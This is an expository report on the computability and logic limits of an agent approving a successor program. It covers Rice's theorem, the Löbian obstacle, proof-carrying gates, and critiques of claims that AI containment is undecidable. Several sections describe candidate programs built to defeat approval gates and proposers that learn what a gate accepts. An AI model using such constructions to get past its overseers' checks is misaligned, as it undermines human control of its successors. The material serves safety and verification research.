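# Two limits on approving a successor program: undecidability and the Löbian obstacle

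## Approving a successor program: the setting and the basic logic

An agent that can write software can also write the program that will act in its place. It may build a separate machine to run that program, or overwrite its own code and continue as the new program. Either way, it has to approve or reject the program before it runs, because it may get no chance to undo a mistake afterwards. The problem comes from research on self-modifying artificial agents, but the tools for studying it come from two older fields, computability theory, which studies what programs can compute, and mathematical logic, which studies what follows from a set of axioms. Each field supplies a theorem that sets a different limit on how well the agent can make this decision.

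In this report, the *parent* is the agent that must decide whether to approve a program, and the *successor* is the program it would build or become. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) calls the parent the "predecessor" and notes that people usually picture the two as one agent at different times. Rewriting oneself is a special case of building a successor, in which the parent does not remain afterward.

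Two theorems limit what a parent can establish about a successor program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that for almost every specification of interest, no method gives the right verdict for every program on whether it meets the specification. Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies even when the parent has read all the code of one particular successor and that successor acts only on proofs. If the successor reasons from the parent's own axioms, the parent cannot prove in general that everything the successor proves is true.

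### Two registers and a penalty

A very small example illustrates both questions. A computer has two registers, memory cells that each hold a number, and both start at 0. The goal is to make their sum 8 and their product 12, which only 2 and 6 will do. Success pays 20 dollars, leaving the registers untouched pays nothing, and any other outcome costs 1,000 dollars. Writing to the registers therefore pays more on average than leaving them alone only if the program is right more than 50 times in 51.

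Suppose a successor writes to the registers at most once. A *specification* is the condition a program must meet to count as good. Here, the specification is that the program never incurs the penalty. A program that does nothing meets this specification, although it is useless.

A successor may contain arbitrary code. For instance, it might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, test whether each is the sum of two primes, and write 5 and 5 into the registers as soon as it finds one that is not. This program is perhaps a dozen lines long and easy to read, but it is good only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, since the conjecture is that no such number exists. Other successors might run to a million lines that the parent cannot understand.

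A different successor writes to the registers only after checking a proof. Each suggestion it receives is a pair of numbers with a text offered as a proof that writing this pair is safe. The successor checks the text line by line against a fixed set of axioms. It writes the pair if the text passes and otherwise does nothing. The suggestions can come from any source, even a careless or hostile one.

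The parent can analyze this second program completely and prove that it never writes a pair without a proof that the pair is safe. The parent must still infer "this pair is safe" from "the successor has a proof that this pair is safe". This inference seems trivial, particularly when the successor's proofs use the parent's own axioms.

Engineers mostly test software and seldom prove things about it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models self-modifying agents that rely on proof instead. Yudkowsky's reason, given when he announced the paper, was that an agent that rewrites itself many times on statistical evidence runs a fresh risk at each rewrite. If each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the agent has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred of them. Proofs carry no such separate risk at each step, but this depends on the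 axioms being true.

Yudkowsky also concedes that the model is very far from a realistic AI, and defends it by a comparison with chess. Describing a perfect player with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, but someone who cannot do even that has not understood the game. One commenter under the announcement objected that if there are ten billion comparably likely models of a self-improving AI, work on any one of them is probably wasted. This is a fair worry about research priorities, but it has less force against the theorems, which hold for any parent that satisfies their hypotheses, though they do not establish which real systems do.

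### Programs, gates and lists

A program is a finite text, and all finite texts can be numbered, so computability theory treats programs as whole numbers. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models agents this way, so a trained model together with the code that runs it counts as a single number. A running program either halts with an output or runs forever.

The *gate* is the procedure by which the parent accepts or rejects a proposed successor. Moser and colleagues require it to be a *total procedure*, one that halts with an answer on every input. If the gate ran forever on some candidates, the parent would have no way to tell a slow verdict from one that will never come. This requirement is demanding because the gate must halt even on candidates that never halt themselves.

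A gate is *reliable* if it never accepts a bad program, and *exhaustive* if it never rejects a good one. Moser and colleagues point out that either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is reliable and one that accepts everything is exhaustive. In the register example, a parent that rejects everything earns nothing, and one that accepts everything will eventually pay 1,000 dollars. It is difficult to build a gate that is both reliable and exhaustive.

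Meeting the register specification is an *extensional property* because it depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, here on what the program writes, and not on its text. Two programs that write the same pair are either both good or both bad, even if their texts differ. Having fewer than a hundred lines, by contrast, is a property of the text, and a machine can check it by counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) calls extensional properties "semantic" and gives returning 0 on every input and halting on every input as examples. Rice's theorem applies to properties of this kind.

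A machine can list the bad programs, meaning those that write a bad pair, even where no total procedure can sort the good programs from the bad. It runs program 1 for one step, then programs 1 and 2 for two steps each, then programs 1 to 3 for three steps each, and so on, adding a program to the list as soon as that program writes a bad pair. Every bad program eventually gets onto the list. A set is *computably enumerable* if some program can list its members one by one like this.

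The list can confirm that a program is bad but not that it is good, because a program missing from it at any given moment may be a bad one that has not yet reached its mistake. If another program could list the good ones, the parent could run both programs and wait for the candidate to appear on one of the lists, and this would be a total procedure. The logician Emil Post stated the general result in 1944 that a total procedure can settle membership in a set exactly when both the set and its complement are computably enumerable.

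### Theories, and sentences about proofs

A *theory* T is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a machine can check. The standard theory of the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, plus an induction axiom for every property that its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can check whether a given sentence is one of them. ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is much stronger, and all ordinary mathematics follows from it.

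The language of PA has terms only for numbers, but its sentences can be about programs and proofs because texts can be coded as numbers, a method Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931. Each symbol gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=", so the sentence "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these numbers as the exponents of successive primes gives a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the sequence. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so it has a number too, and "x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y" becomes an arithmetical relation between x and y. Programs and their computations can be coded in the same way, so "This program never writes 5 and 5" can also be expressed as a sentence of arithmetic.

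For any sentence φ, □φ denotes the arithmetical sentence that some number codes a proof of φ in T. A subscript on the box marks a different theory. φ and □φ are easy to confuse. If φ is "writing 2 and 6 is safe", then φ is about registers and dollars, while □φ is about the existence of a proof of φ in T.

### Checking a proof, finding one and deciding truth

A machine can check a proposed proof of a sentence by testing whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The proposed proof is finite and each test terminates, so the check always ends with a yes or a no. The proof-checking successor does only this, which makes it easy to understand.

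Finding a proof is harder than checking one. The obvious method is to generate all finite texts in order of length and check each one. If φ has a proof, the search will reach it. If φ has none, the search may never end, and there may be no sign along the way of which case holds. The theorems of T are therefore computably enumerable, but for PA, ZFC and other consistent theories with enough arithmetic, no procedure that always halts can tell theorems from non-theorems. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test for being a proof with a test for being a theorem. The formula "x codes a proof of φ" concerns one given number, whereas □φ begins with "there is an x" and puts no bound on x.

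Truth is even harder to compute. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* presents it, any consistent theory with a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentences neither proved nor refuted. Either such a sentence or its negation is true, so the theory fails to prove some truth. A stronger theory may prove that truth, but it will miss others. No program can even list all the truths of arithmetic. If one could, a parent could settle any arithmetical sentence φ by waiting for φ or its negation to appear in the list. The parent could then decide whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing had shown by 1937 that no procedure can do this for every program.

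These points apply to the successor that looks for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture. If the parent is given a proof that the program is good, it can check the proof in about the time it takes to read it. Otherwise, the parent can search for a proof, but the search may never end. Such a program could be good even if PA contains no proof that it is.

### Sound theories and reliable gates

A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, which in symbols is ¬□(0 = 1). It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory need not be sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency. So, if PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a theory that is consistent but not sound.

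The parent in the register example cannot prove that its theory T is sound, or even express this as a single sentence of arithmetic, because by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no arithmetical formula picks out the true sentences. It can instead write down the *soundness schema*, also called a reflection principle, which is the collection of all sentences □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"), one for each φ. To approve the proof-checking successor without working out beforehand which pair it will write, the parent needs an instance of the schema for every pair. The parent can prove the instance for 2 and 6, since it can verify that pair by arithmetic. But the pair 5 and 5 is not safe, so its instance amounts to the claim that T has no proof of a particular falsehood, and therefore that T is consistent.

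Every theorem of PA is true of the whole numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes, so every instance of the schema for PA is true. Löb's theorem limits which of these instances PA can prove. As a result, a parent that acts on proofs cannot approve a successor with the same axioms, a failure that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the *Löbian obstacle*.

Moser and colleagues call a gate "sound" if it never approves a bad update and "complete" if it never blocks a good one, which is common usage in computer science. In logic, both words also apply to theories, and a complete theory proves or refutes every sentence of its language. A gate that accepts a program only with a proof in T that the program meets the specification can still approve a bad program if T has false axioms, because T may then prove that the program meets the specification when it does not.

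Under the original specification, which only forbids the penalty, it is enough for T to be consistent. A program that writes a bad pair does so after finitely many steps, and T can reproduce those steps in a proof, so T would contradict itself if it also proved the program good. Consistency is not enough under a stricter specification that requires a good program to earn the 20 dollars. One consistent but unsound T is PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This T proves that a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and writes 2 and 6 when it finds one, will succeed and earn the money. A gate with a flawless proof checker accepts the program, which then runs forever and earns nothing. Using "sound" only for theories and "reliable" only for gates keeps the premise separate from the conclusion. A parent that wants to prove the gate reliable in this way needs the premise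 that the theory is sound, and has to get that premise from somewhere.

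## Why no procedure can judge every program

A parent cannot avoid questions about axioms by building a gate that gives the right verdict on every program, because no such gate exists for the register specification or for almost any other. The reason is the halting problem, the task of determining from a program's text and input whether the program ever halts.

### From halting to the registers

Suppose that a total procedure D solved the halting problem, so that D(e, w) is "yes" if program number e halts on input w and "no" if it runs forever. A programmer could then write a program G that takes a number n, computes D(n, n), and loops forever if the answer is "yes" but halts if it is "no". Let g be G's number. If D(g, g) is "yes", G loops on input g, and if D(g, g) is "no", G halts on it. D is wrong about G in both cases, so no such procedure exists.

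In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies this result to a gatekeeper that must admit only programs that never perform a forbidden operation. The construction fits the register example. For any program e and input w, a machine can write a successor that simulates e on w without letting the simulated program affect the registers. If the simulation ends, the successor writes 5 and 5. This successor is good exactly when e never halts on w, so a total gate that judged every successor correctly would solve the halting problem. Computer scientists call this kind of translation between problems a *reduction*.

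The reduction also shows that no program can list the good successors. Together with the list of bad ones, such a list would give the parent a total gate. So however long the parent waits, no method will clear every good successor without also clearing some bad ones.

If a good successor must earn the 20 dollars, the reverse is true. A parent can confirm success by running the successor until it writes 2 and 6, but it cannot confirm every failure this way, because a successor that has written nothing so far may still write them. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe the difference in the notation of logic. A Σ₁ statement has the form "some object passes a check that a machine can carry out", and one example is enough to establish it. A Π₁ statement has the form "every object passes such a check", and if there are infinitely many objects, only a proof can establish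 it. "This successor earns the money" is Σ₁, and "this successor never incurs the penalty" is Π₁. Some specifications are harder to check than either. Pérez-Acle shows that if a successor has to answer every request it could ever receive, a machine can list neither the good programs nor the bad ones. Answering one request does not guarantee an answer to the next, and a request that is still waiting may yet be answered.

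### Rice's theorem

A program computes a *partial function*, which assigns an output to each input on which the program halts and nothing to the others. By Rice's theorem, if a set P contains some but not all of the partial functions that programs can compute, then no total procedure can determine, for every program, whether the function it computes belongs to P. Every extensional property that some programs have and others lack is therefore *undecidable*.

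The proof generalizes the reduction above. A program that loops on every input computes the function with no outputs. Suppose this function lies outside P, and choose a program q whose function lies in P. To find out whether e halts on w, write a program that takes any input y, simulates e on w, and then runs q on y. If e halts on w, the new program computes the same function as q, which is in P. If e runs forever on w, the new program never gets past the simulation, so it computes the function with no outputs, which is outside P. A procedure that decided membership in P would therefore solve the halting problem. If the function with no outputs lies in P, the same argument works with a q from outside P and the answers swapped. The register example is this second case, because a successor that loops forever writes nothing and is good. There, q is the program that writes 5 and 5.

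### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

Moser and colleagues prove a closely related theorem about replacing a parent program with a better one. In their model, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 can stand for earning the 20 dollars. The parent p outputs 0 and so scores 0. The gate is a total procedure V, with V(p, q) = 1 if it accepts candidate q as a replacement for p and 0 if it rejects q. A reliable gate accepts only candidates that score higher than the parent, and an exhaustive gate accepts every candidate that scores higher. Their Theorem 1 is that no total gate is both reliable and exhaustive.

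For any gate V and number e, there is a program f(e) that computes V(p, e), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts e and 1 if it rejects e. A machine can produce f(e) by pasting e into a template. The output of f(e) depends on the verdict on e, which is generally a different program. To get a program whose output depends on the verdict on itself, Moser and colleagues use the recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. By this theorem, for every computable transformation of programs, some program q behaves exactly like its transformed version. Here, q behaves exactly like f(q). Programs that print their own source code use the same technique.

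When q runs on input 0, it computes V(p, q), which takes finitely many steps because V is total. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than the parent, so the gate is not reliable. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not exhaustive. In terms of the registers, q does nothing if accepted and writes 2 and 6 if rejected. Under the specification that only forbids the penalty, the corresponding candidate writes 5 and 5 if accepted and nothing if rejected.

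Moser and colleagues, who also checked their proof in the proof-verification language Lean, acknowledge that for a single gate their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. They see an advantage in constructing a specific candidate on which the gate fails, whereas Rice's theorem only rules out a perfect gate. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the older argument also contains such a candidate. Given a gate for the penalty specification, let D(e, w) be "yes" whenever the gate rejects the successor that simulates e on w and then writes 5 and 5. The halting proof turns this D into a program G with number g, and the gate fails on the successor that simulates G on g. If the gate accepts this successor, G halts and the successor writes the bad pair. If the gate rejects it, G loops and the successor never writes anything. Like Moser and colleagues' candidate, it is bad if accepted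 and good if rejected. Kleene's theorem gives a tidier candidate that always halts.

### Search, chance and secrecy

A parent that can find one good successor does not need to judge every program. Theorem 2 of Moser and colleagues concerns this apparently easier task. A searcher receives the parent and the code of a program that generates an endless list of candidates. The searcher must always halt. If the list contains an improvement on the parent, the searcher must return one, and otherwise it must report that it has found none.

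For every searcher, there is a source of proposals that defeats it. The first candidate on the source's list, q, runs the searcher on that same source. If the searcher picks q, then q outputs 0, and otherwise q outputs 1. All the other candidates are copies of the parent. A searcher that picks q has therefore picked a failure, one that picks anything else has picked the parent again, and one that reports nothing has missed q, which in that case is an improvement. Letting the searcher read the source's code does not help. However, the theorem assumes that the searcher must handle every possible source. A parent that writes its own candidates does not have to do this, and in the register example it can write a program that puts 2 and 6 into the registers.

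Tossing coins does not help the gate either. Suppose a randomized gate accepts each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and every other candidate with probability at most 1/3. If the gate halts on every sequence of coin tosses, it has only finitely many possible runs on any given candidate. A deterministic program can simulate all of them, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a total deterministic gate that is always right, which Theorem 1 rules out.

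Hiding the gate's code stops a proposer from building q directly, but q still exists, and the gate would still misjudge it. Moser and colleagues therefore regard secrecy as a defence against a particular attacker, which weakens as the attacker sees more verdicts and learns to predict them. A gate that stores earlier candidates has the same limit, because each state of its memory is in effect a separate gate with its own q.

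Kang and Kim ask whether a good enough statistical model could overcome this limit. They consider a system in which some computable method, possibly a trained model, proposes attacks on a program, and a checker runs each attack to see whether it works. Every attack that passes the check is genuine. But if the system may try only a limited number of attacks on each program, there are infinitely many vulnerable programs for which it finds no attack and wrongly reports that none exists. A better model finds more attacks within the limit, but still makes infinitely many such errors.

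Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a human, arguing that a human is not a total computable procedure. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that, as far as physicists know, no physical process can compute a function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. If this is true of brains, a human reviewer cannot judge every program correctly either, which is a reason to doubt that the exemption matters much. A reviewer may well catch particular programs that a given gate misjudges, though.

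### What each premise does

The proof of Theorem 1 uses several assumptions, and if any one of them does not hold, a suitable gate may exist. In the table, the specification is to earn the 20 dollars.

| Premise | What it does in the proof | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| The gate is total | The candidate gets a verdict and can then do the opposite | Run each candidate and accept it once it earns the money, with no answer for some bad candidates |
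| The gate covers all programs | The self-referring candidate is among the gate's inputs | For a finite collection, look up the verdict in a table |
| The gate is reliable | It may not accept the candidate | Accept everything |
| The gate is exhaustive | It may not reject the candidate | Reject everything |
| The property is extensional | The candidate can change its status by changing what it writes | For a property of the text, inspect the text |
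| The property is non-trivial | There is a good behaviour and a bad one to choose between | Give the same answer every time |
| Run time is unbounded | The candidate has time to run the gate | Run every candidate up to the time limit |

Dropping totality helps only when a machine can list every program that meets the specification. This is possible when the specification requires earning the money, but not when it only forbids the penalty.

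Dropping exhaustiveness always works, but the gate then misses some good programs. A gate that rejects everything, for example, rejects the self-referring candidate, which would have earned 20 dollars. The parent loses some money but approves nothing bad. Useful gates reject less. One example is a proof-carrying gate, which requires a checkable proof with each program. Pérez-Acle shows that if a method never accepts a bad program and its own text is n bits long, it fails to accept some good program whose text is longer than n bits by at most a fixed constant.

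Restricting the gate to finitely many programs removes the obstacle in principle. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settles whether each of 181,385,789 Turing machines with five states and two symbols halts when started on a blank tape. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps, and the proof assistant Coq has verified the result. A correct table of which machines halt also exists for every other number of states, because each number allows only finitely many machines. However, no single program can produce the tables for every number of states.

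Fox tries to prove that for every n, the set of n-state machines that halt on all inputs is undecidable. The proof assumes a correct procedure for each n, then treats these as one procedure that works for all n. But infinitely many separate procedures cannot always be combined into a single program. Also, if the machines' alphabet is fixed, a finite table decides each of Fox's sets.

### One program at a time

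For a single program, the smallest finite collection, a constant answer is enough. An example is the earlier successor that writes 5 and 5 if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. A gate that accepts every program and a gate that rejects every program are both total, and one of them judges this successor correctly. A correct procedure therefore exists, although nobody knows which gate it is. Undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions, so no single yes-or-no question can be undecidable in this sense.

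In the Goldbach case, the parent lacks a proof. Pérez-Acle tested a program of this kind with limits from ten steps up to a million, and it passed every time, but a program that goes wrong only after a million steps would have passed too. For other programs, a proof is easy to find. A successor whose whole text is "write 2 and 6, then stop" is good, and Rice's theorem gives no reason to doubt it.

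Undecidability does not determine how often a gate meets a program that defeats it. From simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is adversarial and not typical. This is reassuring if nobody is trying to get a bad program accepted, but the programs a parent receives are not random. If whatever proposes the successors has learned what the gate accepts, it may search for the candidates that random sampling almost never produces, and the simulations do not show how often it would find them.

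### Claims that the safety of AI is undecidable

Several authors have drawn much larger conclusions from these theorems. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. Its argument assumes a programming language with an operation that harms humans, and a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I and then performs this operation. The program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so no procedure can determine for every program and input whether harm will follow. The argument is correct, and it is the register reduction with harm to humans as the outcome.

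They also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate every Turing machine and that its input may be arbitrarily complex. They conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of the problem. The claims in the paper's title and publicity were stronger than this conclusion. IMDEA Networks, one co-author's institute, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the team had shown control of a superintelligent AI to be impossible.

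*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that engineers study particular programs, while Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

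Simulating a program is different from carrying out its instructions in the world, so a machine that can simulate any program is not necessarily as unpredictable as all programs together. This weakens the answer that Alfonseca and colleagues could draw from their assumption about simulation. Their own proof depends on the difference, because it treats the run of T as harmless because T is isolated. A successor that simulates any program it receives but never touches the registers is obviously good, even though it can simulate every Turing machine. A successor that carries out every instruction of the programs it simulates is obviously bad, because it will write 5 and 5 on some input. The undecidable task is to sort all possible inputs to this second successor into harmful and harmless ones, which is a real limit for anyone who wants to run such a machine behind a filter. CSER suggests building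 AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, though it grants that complex programs may still be hard to predict in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues also dismiss formal verification, the use of proofs to establish that software is correct, on the grounds that it works only for restricted classes of programs, while a superintelligence would be written in a language capable of expressing any program. Nearly all software is written in such languages, including software that engineers have verified, so the choice of language does not rule out verification. It is also wrong to say that the best case is a small but positive rate of error in judging whether a machine is harmful, if that includes approving a harmful one. A reliable gate errs only by rejecting harmless machines.

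Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, prove much the same undecidability result but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They stress that the result concerns arbitrary programs. If designers start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it, they can generate infinitely many systems with that property without needing a gate to judge unfamiliar programs.

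*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most sweeping claims, some of them directly about successors. The paper infers from Rice's theorem that whether a general AI behaves safely is undecidable. As in the Goldbach case, this does not follow for any one system. The paper then models self-modification as a computable rule that assigns a successor to every program. It correctly shows that, for certain properties and rules, no procedure can determine for every program whether the program and its successor both have the property or both lack it. It goes on to conclude that even when a program is known to have the property now, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will have it.

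The paper's own example refutes this step. In that example, the property is halting on every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that can halt only on input 0. No successor has the property, so the correct answer to whether a successor has it is always "no". It is undecidable only whether the current program has the property, and the conclusion assumes that it does. The paper also wrongly claims that safety certificates can last only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. A system that rewrites itself forever, alternating between a program that writes 2 and 6 and one that writes 6 and 2, changes its behaviour at every step and is always good.

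### Properties that depend on how a program works

Fox raises a different objection to Alfonseca and colleagues, arguing that Rice's theorem does not apply to many of the qualities people want in machines. The theorem is about what a program computes, and Fox argues that these qualities also depend on how the program computes it. Fox calls any set of Turing machines a "trait". A trait is semantic if membership depends only on what a machine computes, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits. Alfonseca and colleagues state it for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, which is false because a machine can check whether another machine has exactly ten states.

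According to Fox, containment, morality and intelligence are all probably syntactic. A program might output only harmless text and still leak a secret by writing it into memory, where someone can read it before the program erases it. A self-driving bus with less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car does wrong if it works out the best choice too late. If ChatGPT had needed a year for each reply, people would have thought it less intelligent. Since every program has slower equivalents that compute the same function, a time limit is enough to make a trait syntactic. Fox concludes that it remains open whether these traits are decidable.

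This correction to the use of Rice's theorem is right, and it undermines the claim of Alfonseca and colleagues that intelligence is undecidable, which rests on that theorem alone. It does not undermine their result about harm, which they prove directly from the halting problem without assuming that harm is extensional. A similar proof works even for containment as Fox defines it. For any program e and input w, we can build a program that simulates e on w, in an encoding that reveals nothing, and publishes a secret if the simulation ends. This program is contained exactly when e never halts on w, however strict the rules about its use of memory. As Fox recognizes, syntactic traits can be undecidable, so a trait to which Rice's theorem does not apply is not necessarily decidable, and the reduction from halting often still works.

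The bus example is more promising because it has a time limit. If the bus must choose within a second, a gate can run its program for one second on a given scenario and check the choice. With finitely many scenarios, the gate can check them all. With infinitely many scenarios, and a time limit that grows with the length of the description, judging the program can again require solving the halting problem. On a description n symbols long, a program can simulate e on w for n steps and choose wrongly exactly when e halts within those steps. Every run finishes within the time limit, but the program is safe in all scenarios if and only if e never halts on w.

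## Requiring a proof of safety, and what the requirement gives up

A parent can avoid judging every program by considering only those that come with a proof that they meet the specification, and rejecting the rest. A gate that works this way is called a *proof-carrying gate*. It rejects some good programs, but it always halts, and if its axioms are true, it never accepts a bad one.

### How the gate works

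The gate receives two finite texts, a program q and a proposed proof. It first translates "q meets the specification" into a sentence of arithmetic, then checks the proposed proof line by line against T. Finally, it checks that the last line is the sentence about q, since a valid proof about some other program would not show that q meets the specification. The parent runs q if every check succeeds and otherwise falls back on a default, such as leaving the registers untouched.

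This procedure halts on every pair of texts, because checking a proof always ends. The gate never runs q, so it does not matter whether q would halt. The gate is also reliable if T is sound, because it accepts q only if T proves that q meets the specification, and everything a sound theory proves is true. The argument does not depend on who wrote the program or the proof, so both can come from a source the parent does not trust.

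Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, build an agent around this idea. After each observation, an untrusted component called the suggester proposes an action, with a proof that the action's expected utility (its average payoff, weighted by probability) is at least that of a default action. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. Becoming a different program is one of the possible actions. "Do nothing" is a reasonable default because, as they put it, it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. In the register example, this default earns nothing, and the suggester has to come up with 2 and 6.

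This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the gate checks only whether a particular text proves that q is good, not whether q is good. A rejection is therefore no evidence that q is bad, and the same program may pass later with a better proof.

If a program arrives without a proof, the parent can search for one, but the search must eventually stop if the gate is to be total. Suppose the gate stops after a million steps and rejects the candidate if it has found no proof. Now consider a candidate that runs this gate on itself, writes 5 and 5 if accepted, and does nothing if rejected. If T is sound, the gate cannot find a proof that the candidate is good, because finding one would make the candidate bad. The gate therefore rejects the candidate, which does nothing and so is good. T can prove this by reproducing the gate's run step by step, but the gate does not reach that proof within its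 million steps. A parent that receives the proof from elsewhere can check it and accept the candidate.

### The good programs that have no proof

Some good programs cannot be proved good in T, so the gate rejects them however clever the proposer is. Under the specification that only forbids the penalty, a machine can list the provably good programs by listing the theorems of T, but the reduction from the halting problem showed that no machine can list all the good programs. The two sets are therefore different. If T is sound, every provably good program is good, so the difference consists of good programs without a proof.

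There are infinitely many of these. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add them to the first list by hand and have a complete list of the good programs. The same argument applies to every sound theory whose proofs a machine can check, so replacing T with a stronger such theory lets some more good programs through but still excludes infinitely many.

One of them is a program r that searches through all finite texts for a proof in T that r itself is good, and writes 5 and 5 as soon as it finds one. Such a program exists by Kleene's recursion theorem. If T had such a proof, r would find it and write the bad pair, and T would contradict itself, as it does whenever it proves that a program that writes a bad pair is good. So if T is consistent, no such proof exists, and r searches forever harmlessly. The program r is essentially the unprovable sentence from Gödel's first incompleteness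 theorem, written as a program. Anyone who believes that T is consistent can see that r is good, but the gate will reject r whatever text comes with it.

Which good programs a proof requirement excludes depends on the specification. If a good program is one that eventually outputs 1, a machine can list the good programs by running all programs in parallel, and the record of each good program's run is a proof in T that it is good. A proof-carrying gate for this property therefore accepts every good program, provided that the proposer supplies the record.

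Moser and colleagues use the same property to score programs, yet they conclude that a gate requiring proof of improvement misses infinitely many improvements. Their gate compares a candidate with its parent, and it must work for any parent. A candidate is an improvement if it outputs 1 and the parent never does. If the candidate outputs 1, there is always a proof that it does. If the parent never outputs 1, there may be no proof of that, because a parent that is still running might output 1 later. The set of pairs in which the candidate improves on the parent is therefore not computably enumerable, whereas the set of pairs that the gate can accept is. The gate misses improvements only when there is no proof that the parent fails. If the parent outputs 0 and stops, its failure is easy to prove, so the gate can accept every improvement on it.

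Under the penalty specification, the gate can also reject infinitely many good programs without the parent losing any good behaviour. A programmer can put any program q inside a filter, which simulates q and carries out its write only if the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. One short proof covers all filtered programs. If q is good, the filtered version does exactly what q does. So for every good program that the gate rejects, including r, it accepts another with the same behaviour.

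The filter works because a machine can recognize a forbidden write before carrying it out. If a good program must answer every request it could ever receive, the gate also excludes some good behaviours. A program d can respond to request number n by running the nth program on the list of all programs that T proves good in this sense, then giving a different answer. If T is sound, every program on the list answers every request, so d does too. But d disagrees with each program on the list at least once, so no program that behaves like d has a proof of goodness in T.

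### Programs designed to be understood

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue that Rice's theorem does not make verified self-modification impossible, because a parent can choose which successors it writes. It can restrict itself to programs that are designed to be understood and whose proofs are easy to find. It might write the program and its proof together, and discard any design that it cannot prove good.

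The parent can go further and use a language in which harmful programs cannot be written. Suppose a language has all the usual loops and arithmetic, but its only instruction for changing the registers writes 2 and 6. Every program in this language meets the penalty specification. It is still undecidable whether an arbitrary program in the language will ever halt, or ever earn the 20 dollars, but the parent can rule out the penalty just by checking that the text is in the language. Melo and colleagues' proposal to combine verified components by safe operations follows the same strategy.

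*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) uses a restricted language for AI agents that write their own tools. An agent that keeps repeating a series of steps, such as reading every file in a directory to collect unfinished tasks, can write the steps once as a program in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Every operation that touches files, the network or another process requires a token as an input, and the agent receives tokens only for what its user has allowed. A Lean program's type specifies its inputs, so it shows which tokens the program needs. A program that doesn't take a network token as an input cannot express a request to the network.

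Eisenach and colleagues prove in Lean that if their system admits a program, that program directly uses only approved building blocks. They do not prove that tokens cannot be forged, and rely on the build process to prevent forgery. The guarantee also covers only what a program can reach. A program allowed to write to one directory can still fill it with nonsense, and its type would not show this.

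### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists built a working version of the gate in the 1990s and called it *proof-carrying code*. A computer that accepts programs from strangers publishes a safety policy, and anyone who supplies a program must attach a proof that it obeys the policy. This works without a signature or any trust in the program's author.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this to packet filters, small programs that select network traffic and run inside the kernel, the core of an operating system. They wrote the filters by hand in assembly language. Each filter's proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. After that, the filters ran without any safety checks and faster than filters made safe by other methods. Finding the proofs was harder. According to Lee (1996), the team's theorem prover needed about 5 to 10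 seconds per filter when it worked unaided, and it sometimes got stuck until a programmer supplied a new fact about arithmetic. The design is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the proposer does the finding.

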